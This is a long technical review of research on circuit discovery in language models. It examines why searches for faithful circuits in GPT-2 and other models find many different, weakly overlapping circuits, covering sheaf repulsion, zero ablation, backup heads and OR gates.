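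A circuit can be less faithful than a smaller one it contains. Wu and colleagues measured unfaithfulness, the distance between a circuit's recovered score and the ideal value of 1, on single prompts. For one subject-verb agreement prompt, it was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 as they added more. This happened mainly because the full model's response to this prompt was close to zero, and dividing by it turns a modest gap into a huge one. The gap itself can also grow, because some edges push the answer up and others push it down, so a circuit can get worse when it gains an edge before the one that offsets it.

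Wu and colleagues therefore also report the worst value at a given size or any larger size they tested, so that a circuit doesn't look good just because the researcher stopped adding edges at a lucky point.

The size limit can also change which method looks best. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, the graph-learning method GCL ranked the edges about as well overall as ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG. But when circuits could be no larger than the known correct one, the three older methods recovered more of the correct edges.

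### Varying seven choices at once

Ajay Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* combines all these choices in one experiment on GPT-2 small and IOI. The experiment tests whether two competent analysts would describe the same model in compatible terms, which they would need to do if companies used circuits as evidence under the EU's AI Act. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and took every option from published software.

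The seven choices are the objective used to score the edges, the ablation, the source of the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the threshold, the prompt format, and the seed, which here selects the prompts. One of the objectives crashed in every run, which left 15,840 combinations. For each combination, the threshold rule either selects one of several circuits with between 10 and 10,000 edges or rejects them all. It selected a circuit for 7,561 combinations.

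A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed). The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%, and only 1% of pairs overlapped by more than 80%. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, at 41.1% of the total, was that the behaviour lies in the early layers and the circuit is distributed. The next, at 28.5%, was that the behaviour lies in the late layers and the circuit is sparse.

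Differences in circuit size explain many of these low overlaps. A third of the selected circuits have 10 edges and 27% have 10,000. About 18% of all pairs combine a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one, and the overlap of such a pair can't exceed 0.1% even if the small circuit lies wholly inside the large one. In about 79% of all pairs, the two circuits differ in size, always by a factor of at least two.

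Size affects the statements as well. This table shows how often they differ between circuits of the same size, compared with random sets of edges:

| Edges | Combinations | Statements differ, found circuits | Statements differ, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
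| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Every circuit with 5,000 or more edges gets the same statement, "early layers, distributed", and these circuits account for 87% of that statement's appearances. A circuit this large includes so much of the model that its statement no longer depends on which edges it contains. The contrast between the two most common statements, which Mahale describes as contradictory, is largely between huge circuits and small ones.

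Among circuits of the same size, the statements differ in 27% of pairs for circuits that the searches found and 42% for random circuits. Without the size restriction, the order reverses, with 73% for the circuits that the searches found and 68% for random ones. Random sets of 1,000 edges or more look stable because they touch every component and always lead to the same statement.

The 27% average includes the two largest circuit sizes, where the statements never differ. Below 5,000 edges, they differ in about 45% of same-size pairs. So the searches do give information about where the behaviour lies, at least for small circuits, but two analysts who both report a small circuit would still often disagree about the layers.

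Standardising just one of the other choices helps much less. If every analyst used the same metric, the share of differing pairs would fall from 73.2% to 59.4%. Fixing the ablation would leave it at 70.1%, the scoring objective at 70.2%, the threshold at 70.7%, the source of corrupted prompts at 70.9%, the prompt format at 72.3%, and the seed at 73.1%. The ablation and the corrupted prompts together account for 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), yet fixing either one barely changes the share of differing pairs. One likely reason is that their effects depend on each other, so circuit size can still vary with one when the other is fixed.

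### Do the circuits at least succeed on the same prompts?

Circuits with different edges might still behave alike. To test this, Mahale used measures from Makou and colleagues and recorded whether each circuit got each prompt right. On average, pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, meaning both were right or both were wrong.

That figure has to be compared with chance, because two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts would agree on 90.5% of them even if their mistakes were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is 0 when two circuits agree only as often as their accuracies predict by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The kappa here was 0.015, so knowing that one circuit got a prompt right barely helps predict whether another did. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

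This is convincing for the whole collection, but less so for circuits that do the task well. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. Circuits at 51% are near chance, and two such circuits will have a kappa near zero whatever edges they contain. Among the most accurate circuits, agreement reached 92%, and kappa depends on a few errors that may be by small margins. Kappa remained below 0.05 at every size, so even the accurate circuits tend to fail on different prompts. But they give the same answer on most prompts, and a low kappa doesn't show whether they compute it in the same way.

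The poor circuits got into the collection because the threshold rejected only 0.3% of the combinations that used comprehensiveness, one of the four metrics. Comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when the circuit is removed, and a circuit can matter to the full model without being able to do the task by itself. The threshold rejected 63% of the combinations that used KL divergence, 68% of those that used logit difference, and 78% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the final collection instead of the planned 25%.

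So the experiment measures disagreement among defensible analyses, not among equally faithful circuits. It also covers only one model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M. A different result would not be surprising, because the statements depend so much on circuit size.

### Whole components or single neurons

Most of the circuits so far are sets of edges between attention heads and MLP blocks. A circuit can also be a set of these components, or of individual neurons, of which each MLP block has thousands. Li and Subramani compared these options on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks included IOI, addition and science questions.

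They took the top 10% of units for each of 1,000 prompts, and defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They then asked how much of a single prompt's circuit belongs to the task's circuit, and whether removing the task's circuit hurts that task more than removing another task's circuit does. These are the results:

| Unit and method | Share of a prompt's circuit found in the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit |
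|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are consistent across prompts, but they are also much the same for every task. Removing the addition circuit harmed question answering about as much as removing the question-answering circuit did. Neuron circuits are specific to their task, but few neurons recur across prompts for the same task. IOI is an exception, since removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

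The small number of components explains some of this. Each of the two Gemma models has 234 components, so the top 10% is only about 23. Each model has 26 MLP blocks, and these made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the two models' EAP-IG circuits. If two circuits each contain 23 of the same 26 blocks, they must share at least 20, an overlap of at least 77%, whatever the tasks are. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests a general role rather than a part in any one task.

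High overlap between repeated searches can be misleading. If circuits for unrelated tasks overlap just as much, the search may be finding parts that the model needs for every task. Circuits for other tasks are therefore a better baseline than random circuits, which are too weak.

Li and Subramani also built circuits from features, which are patterns of activity that a separate network extracts from the model and are often easier to interpret than neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, feature circuits were about as specific to their task as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across prompts.

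## How different can two faithful circuits be?

Rerunning a search may understate how different two faithful circuits can be. Two DiscoGP sheaves from different seeds share about a fifth of their combined edges, but the search doesn't try to avoid edges it has used before. To find the largest possible difference, researchers have to search for it directly.

### Steering a search away from its earlier result

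Chen and colleagues built such a search, called overlap-aware sheaf repulsion (OASR), by adding one term to DiscoGP's training loss. They first run DiscoGP as usual and record the edges of the resulting sheaf as a set R. They then search again with a penalty on every edge of R that the new sheaf uses. Repeating this gives a series of sheaves, each penalized for using edges that earlier searches selected.

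The full loss is:

loss = fidelity + λ₁ × sparsity + λ₂ × completeness + λ₃ × overlap

The researcher chooses the three weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. The terms are:

- Fidelity is −Σ log p(ŷ), summed over the prompts, where ŷ is the full model's answer and p(ŷ) is the probability that the sheaf gives it. It is small when the sheaf confidently gives the same answers as the full model.
- Sparsity is (1/|E|) Σ q(e), summed over all edges of the model. Here q(e) is the probability that a random draw of the masks turns edge e on, so the term is the expected share of edges in use.
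- Completeness is −Σ (1/K) Σ log p′(y), summed over the prompts and the K possible answers, where p′ is the probability given by the rest of the model once the sheaf is gone. With two names, each prompt contributes 0.69 if the rest of the model is split 50:50 and 1.20 if it is split 90:10.
- Overlap is (1/|E|) Σ q(e), the same sum as sparsity but only over the edges in R.

An ordinary edge therefore carries a penalty of λ₁/|E|, and an edge from an earlier sheaf carries a penalty of (λ₁ + λ₃)/|E|. The search can still keep an edge of R if the edge lowers the fidelity loss by more than its penalty, so edges that survive the penalty are more likely to matter than edges that two ordinary runs happen to share.

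### The most different pair for IOI

With this method, Chen and colleagues found two IOI sheaves, A and B, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both get every prompt right. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either, an overlap of 4.1%.

Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 edges, or about 46, for an overlap of 1.9%. A and B share roughly twice as many. The number for random sets would typically vary by only six or seven, so chance does not explain the excess. The overlap is still small, since more than nine-tenths of each sheaf lies outside the other.

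This pair has the lowest overlap that Chen and colleagues found for IOI. In a separate series of 20 penalised searches, the first two IOI sheaves shared 213 of 1,654 edges, or 12.9%. The lowest-overlap pair can show that two sheaves this different exist, but it is weak evidence of how different a second sheaf will usually be.

The penalty usually seems to have a modest effect. In six of the nine tasks that Chen and colleagues studied, the penalised and unpenalised series begin with a sheaf of the same size and accuracy, apparently the same one, so comparing the second sheaves measures the penalty's effect fairly cleanly. The average overlap between the first and second sheaf was 18% without the penalty and 15% with it, and on one task it did not fall.

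A and B are also less independent than their low overlap suggests. Cutting A's edges from the full model lowers its accuracy to 46.2%, and cutting B's lowers it to 45.8%, both slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Cutting A removes only 96 of B's 1,289 edges, but the remaining 1,193 can't do the task even with most of the rest of the model intact.

Either some of the 96 shared edges are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with what remains of B. In both cases, B does not take over when A is removed. The completeness term encourages this result because it favors a sheaf whose removal disables the task, and a sheaf that left a complete working alternative untouched would usually do badly on it. The term therefore favors including any edge that the rest of the model needs for the task, which conflicts with the overlap term when the earlier sheaf already uses that edge.

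### Mostly the same components, with different wiring

Chen and colleagues repeated the two-sheaf search on eight other tasks. One is BLiMP, a benchmark of grammar tests, and six are individual tests from it. The last is Python documentation. They also measured how many nodes (attention heads, MLP blocks, input and output) each pair had in common. The final column shows the node overlap between random sets containing the same shares of the model's nodes:

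| Task | Accuracy of the two sheaves | Edge overlap | Node overlap | Node overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 64.2% | 54% |
| BLiMP grammar tests | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 66.9% | 62% |
| "herself" or "himself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 62.1% | 52% |
| "herself" or "themselves" | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 61.4% | 54% |
| Noun after "this" or "these" | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 55.3% | 39% |
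| Same, irregular nouns | 100%, 99.0% | 6.2% | 49.0% | 38% |
| Same, with an adjective | 98.5%, 97.0% | 7.5% | 67.2% | 53% |
| Same, irregular with an adjective | 100%, 99.0% | 6.4% | 71.8% | 54% |
| Python documentation | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 93.0% | 79% |

The edge overlap ranges from 4.1% to 11.0%. Outside IOI, these figures are probably well above chance, although Chen and colleagues again call them close to it. Penalised sheaves for the other eight tasks average between 384 and 1,000 edges. Random sets of those sizes would overlap by 0.6% to 1.6%, so if the sheaves in each pair are of typical size, they overlap about four to ten times as much as random sets would.

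More importantly, the two sheaves in each pair share 49% to 93% of their combined nodes, so they differ mostly in how components are connected rather than being mechanisms in separate parts of the model.

Two sheaves can easily use the same head without sharing any edge into it, because the graph has many edges into each head. GPT-2 small has 445 places where a component or the output reads from the residual stream, counting each head's query, key and value separately. On average, 73 edges lead into each place, and Sheaf A keeps only 2.6 of them.

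However, high node overlap is weak evidence that the sheaves rely on the same components in the same way. The objective penalises edges, not nodes, and the two IOI sheaves contain 68% and 73% of all nodes, so they must share many of them. The last column shows that node overlap in the real pairs exceeds chance by only 4 to 18 percentage points.

A and B overlap most in the early layers and share very few edges in the middle and late ones. They also distribute the edges into MLP blocks differently across the middle layers. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the two are organised differently and are not just a reshuffling of equivalent parts. On Python documentation, however, the two sheaves have very similar profiles across layers despite an overlap of only 11%. Structure alone can't show whether the sheaves work differently, and Makou and colleagues found structural differences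 between circuits that did not correspond to functional ones.

### What twenty sheaves have in common

If every sheaf needs some common core, that core should survive when many sheaves are compared. Chen and colleagues ran 20 searches per task with the penalty and 20 without it. This table follows the IOI series as the number of sheaves grows:

| Sheaves compared | In all of them, no penalty | In at least one, no penalty | In all of them, with penalty | In at least one, with penalty |
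|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 897 | 897 | 918 | 918 |
| 2 | 292 | 1,576 | 213 | 1,654 |
| 3 | 128 | 2,183 | 105 | 2,240 |
| 5 | 64 | 3,089 | 41 | 3,399 |
| 10 | 32 | 4,752 | 25 | 4,856 |
| 16 | 23 | 5,989 | 11 | 6,732 |
| 20 | 20 | 6,560 | 11 | 7,382 |

The mutual overlap of the penalised sheaves falls from 12.9% for two sheaves to 0.15% for all 20. Part of this fall comes from the measure itself, because adding a sheaf can never enlarge the common set or shrink the combined one.

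The number of common edges is more informative. Four random sets of about 930 edges would almost never have one in common, yet 11 edges appear in all 20 sheaves despite the penalty for reusing them. The count doesn't fall after the sixteenth sheaf. The other tasks give similar results. With the penalty, 9 to 37 edges are common to all 20 sheaves, compared with 17 to 50 without it.

The penalty reduces accuracy only slightly. Average accuracy on IOI falls from 99.95% to 99.59%, and the largest fall on any task is 1.9 percentage points. In Pythia-160M, the penalty reduces the number of edges common to all the IOI sheaves from 50 to 39. On Python documentation, the number falls from 28 to 5, although accuracy there is only about 80% in both series.

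Chen and colleagues interpret the shared edges in two ways. In the main text, they conclude that adding sheaves does not lead to a common core. In an appendix, they write that the shared edges can be seen as highly robust or even essentially indispensable. We can decide between these readings by testing what the shared edges can do by themselves.

### A sheaf of three edges

Chen and colleagues took the edges shared by increasing numbers of IOI sheaves, dropped any that did not lie on a path from input to output, and set all other edges in the model to zero. Accuracy stayed above 90% as the number of shared edges shrank to 11, while the rest of the model performed near chance.

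An average penalised IOI sheaf has about 929 edges. Eleven of them account for more than 90% accuracy, so the other 918 add less than ten percentage points. Most of the edges that differ between sheaves therefore contribute little to accuracy, at least individually. Because Jaccard overlap gives every edge equal weight, two sheaves can get most of their accuracy from the same few edges and still have a very low overlap.

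A search through the subsets of these 11 edges then found a sheaf with only three. They run from the input to MLP 0 (the first MLP block), from MLP 0 to the value input of head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero), and from that head to the output. This chain alone gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right.

To see whether the full model needs these edges, Chen and colleagues removed them in every combination and left everything else in place:

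| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input → MLP 0 | 99.9% |
| MLP 0 → head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 → output | 99.8% |
| MLP 0 → head 10.7 and head 10.7 → output | 31.6% |
| Input → MLP 0 and head 10.7 → output | 31.4% |
| Input → MLP 0 and MLP 0 → head 10.7 | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Removing any one of the three edges from the full model lowers performance by at most 0.2 percentage points, but removing any two lowers it substantially. A method that tests edges one at a time in the full model would therefore rate all three as almost unimportant.

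Whether an edge is indispensable depends on which other parts of the model are running. When the three-edge sheaf runs by itself, its edges form the only path from input to output. Every edge is then indispensable, because removing any one cuts the output off from the prompt.

The results for removing two edges are hard to explain. Once the edge from head 10.7 to the output is gone, the edge from MLP 0 into that head can affect the answer only through the few later components that also read from the head. Yet cutting the MLP 0 edge as well lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. The table doesn't show how such a limited route could have so large an effect, so an independent replication would be valuable.

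### Can a sheaf avoid the three edges?

Further tests suggest that the three edges are a common core, at least for IOI as a whole. When Chen and colleagues removed them from the 20 penalised sheaves, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they barred DiscoGP from using any of the three, it failed to find a sheaf with more than 80% accuracy. Such a sheaf may still exist, but if none does, A and B must each contain at least one of these edges, however little they overlap.

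The result changed when Chen and colleagues split IOI by the order of the names. The answer is the second name in "John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and the first name in "Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The usual dataset mixes the two orders equally. When run on each order separately, DiscoGP found sheaves that did the task well without any of the three edges, using less than 3.5% of the model's edges. Chen and colleagues conclude that the core looks indispensable only because IOI pools two kinds of prompt.

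A simpler explanation is that splitting the task makes it easier. If the answer is always the second name, a sheaf can succeed by copying that name, without detecting that "John" appears twice. This shortcut would fail on half of the mixed prompts. The sheaves for the separate orders may therefore be performing a different task, in which case they don't show that IOI can be done without the core.

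Testing each of these sheaves on the other order would help show whether it tracks repetition or copies the name in a fixed position. A sheaf that tracks repetition should still do well, while one that copies by position should get nearly every prompt wrong.

The evidence therefore shows that not every edge of a core has to be essential on its own, although there could still be a small core whose edges matter together. Chen and colleagues ran this analysis only for IOI. The other tasks also have edges common to all 20 sheaves, but it is not known how much of each task those edges can do alone.

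### Disjoint groups of neurons

Even the most different pair of sheaves shares some edges. When the set of components is small enough, researchers can check every subset to find out whether two subsets with no components in common have the same effect.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) did this with groups of 12 neurons from MLP blocks. It used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to work out that the main character is Simba and then answer "Scar". Yavuz calls the intermediate answer, here "Simba", the bridge.

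For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons that seemed likely to affect the answer and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. Each test replaced the activity of the neurons in the subset with their activity on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer "flips" if the model then gives the bridge a higher logit than the correct answer. Yavuz looked for minimal flipping subsets, which flip the answer although no smaller part of them does. Two such subsets with no neuron in common are disjoint alternatives.

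The experiment covered 10 or 11 questions in each of three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. Replacing all 12 neurons flipped the answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. These are the results for those 28 cases:

| Model | Answers flipped by the full group | Of these, cases with disjoint alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
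| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

Disjoint alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the gap between the logits of the correct answer and the bridge before any intervention. With a margin below 4, 13 of 15 cases had disjoint alternatives. With a margin of 4 or more, only 4 of 13 did, and in the other nine every pair of flipping subsets shared at least one neuron. This pattern is tentative and needs to be tested again, because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the Qwen results. The questions with large margins may also differ from the others in other ways.

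The number of alternatives depends partly on how close the model already was to changing its answer. If the neurons' effects added up, two disjoint subsets could each flip the answer only if the whole group's effect were more than twice the margin. The median effect of the whole group was 1.5 times the margin in Qwen and 1.8 to 1.9 times in the other two models, which fits Qwen having the fewest alternatives. The neurons' combined effect was somewhat less than the sum of their individual effects, so alternatives can exist even when the combined effect is a little below twice the margin.

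On the Lion King question, the group of 12 neurons was also too small to contain two disjoint flipping subsets for Gemma or Llama. The smallest flipping subset had four neurons in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama, so two disjoint subsets would need at least 14 neurons in Gemma and 16 in Llama. There may be disjoint alternatives among the thousands of neurons that Yavuz did not select.

Yavuz's subsets also meet a different standard from sheaves. A sheaf has to produce the right answer with everything else switched off, whereas these neurons only have to change the answer of an otherwise intact model. Two disjoint subsets can each push the model towards "Simba", so there is more than one way to disturb the computation, but this doesn't show that the model has two ways to reach "Scar".

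### What zero ablation can show about the intact model

The low-overlap pairs and the three-edge sheaf both depend on setting excluded edges to zero. Yu and colleagues object that other replacements leave information behind, and they rejected the criticism that zeros push a model far from the signals it normally handles. In their 2025 paper, they added that for nearly all purposes, a circuit that can't operate by itself isn't worth discovering.

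By that standard, sheaves A and B each pass a demanding test. Each sheaf's edges can do the task when every other edge is turned off. But this result comes from an altered network, and the intact model may do the task differently.

A sheaf can behave differently in isolation than in the intact model because components respond to the sum of their inputs. Suppose a neuron outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise. One edge in the sheaf contributes +2, and an edge outside it contributes −3. The neuron outputs 2 in the isolated sheaf but 0 in the intact model, where its total input is −1. The isolated sheaf then relies on a signal that never occurs when the whole model runs. Transformers also rescale the summed input before it reaches each component, so a signal that is normally a small part of the total can become much stronger when the rest is zero.

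The three-edge sheaf is probably an example. It has an edge to the value input of head 10.7 but none to the head's query or key, which determine where the head attends. With both at zero, the head should attend equally to every token so far.

Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the logits of the names it attends to. In the sheaf, it would therefore lower the logit of "John" twice, because the name appears twice, and that of "Mary" only once, leaving "Mary" ahead. In the intact model, the head attends mainly to "Mary" and so lowers the logit of the right answer. If this explanation is correct, the sheaf gets the answer by a method that the intact model does not use, even though every edge in the sheaf comes from that model.

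Chen and colleagues write that their alternative sheaves are already present and active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. In one sense this is true of any set of edges, because every edge carries a signal whenever the full model runs. But a test that silences everything outside a sheaf can't show whether the full model also carries out that sheaf's computation. Comparing the signals inside the isolated sheaf with those on the same edges in the intact model would test this more directly.

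Removing edges by setting them to zero has a related problem. In a separate experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin between the answers by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, so by the usual standard the 12 neurons seemed to matter for these questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect.

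The neurons were active at nearly the same level on every question. Their activity was typically 2.53 and within 0.12 of its average on other questions. Zero ablation had removed a constant signal that the answer depended on, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular capital.

The same could be true of the three IOI edges. A model that had only lost the information about which name to give would be right about half the time. With these edges cut, the model favors the correct name on only 31% of prompts, so the cuts also tilt it towards the repeated name. Replacing the signals on these edges with signals from prompts about other people would show how much of the drop comes from losing information about the names and how much from losing a signal that is the same on every prompt.

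## Why do so many faithful circuits exist?

Repeated searches can show that a model has several faithful circuits, but not why. Researchers have offered three explanations. A network may be wide enough to hold more than one complete solution, its components may be able to replace one another, or there may be more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs. We can check each explanation against what the searches found.

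### Testing every circuit in a tiny network

Nobody can test every circuit in GPT-2 small, but we can do so in a network with a handful of neurons. XOR is a convenient task. Two inputs, x and y, are each 0 or 1, and the answer should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This hand-built network solves it with four hidden neurons:

| Neuron | Activity | x=0, y=0 | x=1, y=0 | x=0, y=1 | x=1, y=1 | Weight in the output |
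|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | max(0, x + y) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| B | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| C | max(0, x − y) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| D | max(0, y − x) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The network outputs 1 if the weighted sum of the neurons is above 0.5. The sum is 2 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, so the network is always right.

The network has 12 edges, two into each neuron and one out. If we ignore circuits with dead ends, each neuron is either absent or connected to the output with x, y or both as its input. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 circuits. When we set the excluded edges to zero and try all four inputs, 30 of the 256 circuits make no errors.

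Most of the 30 faithful circuits contain unnecessary edges. Only five are minimal, meaning that removing any edge causes an error. Two of them share no edges at all. One uses A and B to compute "at least one, but not both", and the other uses C and D to compute "x alone, or y alone". The full network computes both and adds the results, so neither can be singled out as the circuit for XOR.

The number of faithful circuits depends on the network's width. A network with just neurons A and B also solves XOR, but only one of its 16 circuits solves it without errors.

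Even a single circuit can have more than one interpretation. In the circuit with neurons A and B, we could describe the output as "A and not B" or as "exactly one of A and B", because the two descriptions differ only when B is active without A, which never happens. More demanding tests may not settle such questions. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, an essay on choosing between circuits, concludes that counterfactual tests settle more than observation or intervention alone but still leave the edges undetermined.

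*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that wider networks are also less identifiable. In small networks trained on Boolean tasks, whose inputs are true or false, larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on large weights, were only weakly correlated with uniqueness.

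Task complexity was also a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway, but the number of redundant circuits grew. So having many circuits doesn't imply having many mechanisms. The XOR network has 30 error-free circuits but only two strategies, since the other three minimal circuits also add x and y and then use B to correct for the case where both are 1.

A transformer is much wider than these toy networks, and a task such as IOI uses only a small part of what the transformer can do, so we should expect many equivalent circuits. But we can't infer from results on toy networks how many there are or how much they overlap.

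### Heads that take over when others fail

Researchers had found redundancy in language models before they began comparing circuits. Wang and colleagues traced the model's answer on IOI prompts mainly to three "name mover" heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When they knocked these heads out, other heads that do not normally move the name to the output began to do so. They called these heads "backup name movers".

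McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this kind of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named person plays. For each layer, they compared two measures of importance:

- The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer.
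- The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt and all later layers respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of the layer's output. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more to the answer.

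Part of the compensation came from some late MLP blocks that normally lower the logit of the preferred answer. They lowered it less when an earlier layer stopped raising it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLP blocks. Much of the 70% comes from weaker suppression, so it doesn't measure how much of the computation has a backup.

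Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. But backup behavior also appears in Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would make robustness useful, but they call this conjecture.

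When a head is removed, a later head can largely make up for the loss. This effect was discovered during work on an automated search similar to ACDC. It can make the earlier head look unimportant, so such a search may cut that head and keep the later one instead.

Later layers can also counteract earlier ones when nothing is ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared every pair of layers by the vectors they add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while layers further apart did not. This pattern did not appear until later in training. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion.

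If one edge writes a signal and another lets the next layer cancel part of it, a search might get a similar score whether it keeps both edges or drops both. This could produce alternative circuits in models with this pattern. However, Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, the model researchers have studied most, so it can't explain the results there.

### AND, OR and adder gates

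Backup heads are one example of a more general pattern. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) divide the edges entering a component into three kinds of gate. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who wrote *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.) In an AND gate, the component affects the output only if all the edges are present. In an OR gate, one edge is enough. In an adder gate, each edge contributes separately, so removing any edge weakens the effect.

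Their toy transformer shows how a search handles an OR gate. Two heads each send a signal of 1 to a component that outputs 1 − max(0, 1 − total), where total is the sum of the signals. The output is 1 if at least one signal remains and 0 if neither does. If a greedy search starts with the first head, removing it doesn't change the output, so the search cuts that edge. Removing the second head would then reduce the output from 1 to 0, so the search keeps it. If the search starts with the second head, it keeps the first instead. Both circuits reproduce the output perfectly, but they have no head in common.

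Edge Pruning also keeps one of the gate's two edges, and the starting values of its masks determine which. EAP finds neither, because it scores each edge while the other is still active. The two signals then total 2, so a small change in either one doesn't affect the output, and both edges score zero.

A smallest faithful circuit therefore contains every edge of the AND and adder gates but only one edge from each OR gate. The number of such circuits is the product of the OR gates' edge counts, so twenty OR gates with two edges each would give 2^20 circuits, or about a million.

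Chen, Zhu and colleagues ran each search in two directions to find gates in GPT-2 small. Noising, the usual direction, starts from the clean run and corrupts edges, while denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores them. Denoising finds all the edges in an OR gate because restoring any one of them recovers the output. The researchers therefore classed edges found only by denoising as OR edges, edges found only by noising as AND edges, and edges found by both as adder edges.

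They then removed one or two edges at a time to check these labels. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, but this is true almost by definition, because otherwise they would have found the edge by noising. A comparison with Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit is better evidence. The OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function, while the AND gates tended to combine heads with different functions, as we would expect if OR gates join interchangeable heads.

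### How much of the variation do OR gates explain?

If OR gates cause the variation between runs, searching in both directions should reduce it, because the circuits would then include all the alternatives. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested this with 30 random seeds. They counted the edges that appear in one circuit of a pair but not in the other, and measured how far this number fell when they added denoising. These are the reductions for IOI:

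| Edges per circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 500 | 14.7 | 1.8 | 44.5 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The variation fell for every method, but not by much. For Edge Pruning it fell by 44.5 edges, whereas two circuits of 500 edges can differ by up to 1,000. Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning's original loss to find IOI circuits of nearly this size, and the least similar pair differed by about 490 edges. The two experiments used different setups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the variation has some other cause, or that adding denoising recovers only some of the OR gates.

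Simple two-way gates would also produce more overlap than DiscoGP found. If every edge in a sheaf were a random choice between two alternatives, two sheaves would share half their edges, an overlap of 33%. The two IOI sheaves from different seeds overlapped by 18.5%. To produce this figure by random choice, each edge would need about three interchangeable versions on average. If some edges were essential to every sheaf, the others would need more.

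Complement accuracy is harder to reconcile with the gates. If a circuit uses only one side of an OR gate, removing it leaves the other side intact, so the rest of the model should still be able to do the task. By Chen, Zhu and colleagues' reasoning, a circuit that is both fully faithful and fully complete must contain every edge of every gate, so such circuits could differ only in superfluous edges. Yet IOI sheaves A and B overlap little, both have perfect accuracy, and removing either one reduces the accuracy of the rest of the model to slightly below chance.

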